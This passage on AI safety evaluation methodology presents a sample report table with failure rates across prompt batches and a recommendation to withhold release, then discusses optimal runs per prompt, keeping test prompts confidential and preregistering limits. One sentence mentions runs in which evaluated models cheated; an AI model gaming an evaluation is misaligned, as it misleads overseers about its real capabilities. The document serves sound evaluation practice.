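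| Test | We ran 40 prompts 50 times each under one condition. We fixed the number of runs in advance, excluded none, and treat the judge's verdicts as correct. |
| Selection | We wrote 20 prompts from a threat list (A), kept 15 that an earlier model failed (B) and found 5 by adversarial search (C). We don't know how many prompts the earlier model passed or how many the search tried. |
| Failure rates | A: 0.4% (standard error 0.4 points). B: 5.5% (2.1). C: 6.0% (3.7). The pooled rate of 3.0% is not an estimate of the rate in use. |
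| Assumptions | At most 5% of requests resemble nothing in the test, and at least 90% of the rest resemble batch A. Both figures are the product manager's estimates. We have no usage logs. |
| Failure rate in use | 0.38–5.9%, or 0–6.7% allowing for sampling error. |
| Tipping points | The upper rate passes 1% if more than 0.04% of requests are uncovered and all of them fail, or if 5% are uncovered and more than 1.8% of those fail. Sampling error alone could also put the rate above 1%. |
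| Conclusion | The test does not show whether the failure rate in use is below 1%. We recommend withholding the system for now. |
| Next test | Draw 1,000 requests at random from a supervised customer trial and run each once. Release if four or fewer fail. |

METR similarly published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating runs that involved cheating. Those figures showed how the result depended on which runs were included, whereas the report above shows how it depends on which prompts users send.

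### Cost, confidentiality and convenient limits

New prompts usually cost more than new runs, so the cheapest design depends on the ratio of the two costs. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to obtain and a run costs $c_r$, the number of runs per prompt that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}},$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of single runs of the same prompt and $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between prompts. In batch A the second ratio is about 15. If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, the evaluator should run each prompt about 17 times. Fifty runs would be the best choice only if a prompt cost about 160 times as much. (The 15 is a rough guide, because a single prompt produced all of batch A's failures.)

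One reason to withhold prompts is that developers can train a system on published ones and attackers can copy them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, governance, credentials and validity testing, and not necessarily to test items still in use. The model report contains no prompt text, and a reader who also has the number of failures on each prompt can recalculate every figure in it. Developers can similarly protect customers' privacy by sorting a random sample of requests themselves and sharing only four counts, one for each batch and one for uncovered requests. Outsiders would then have to trust the sorting, unless the developer let an auditor check some of it.

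A harder problem is that an evaluator can choose limits to suit a conclusion. If at least 90% of requests resemble batch A and none are uncovered, the upper rate is 0.96% and the system passes. If the minimum is 89% instead, the upper rate is 1.02% and the system does not pass. An evaluator who has already seen the failure rates could easily persuade themselves that 90% is justified.

The usual response is to register the limits, and the evidence for them, before running the test. Under PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, evaluators decide and justify at the design stage how they will analyse the data and which estimates they will produce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme. To earn its highest mark for avoiding selective reporting, researchers must publish failures and null results alongside successes, and must either specify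 their main outcomes in advance or clearly explain a later choice.

Registration doesn't make a limit reasonable. An evaluator who knows how an earlier model did on the same prompts can guess which limits will be convenient and register those. It would help if someone with no stake in the release set the limits. Publishing the tipping points also makes the choice less important, because a reader who thinks only 80% of requests resemble batch A can see that the system fails the test under that assumption. If better evidence arrives after registration, the evaluator can report the results under both the old and new limits, as Williams and colleagues did when they published the figures from before and after they revised their registered analysis.
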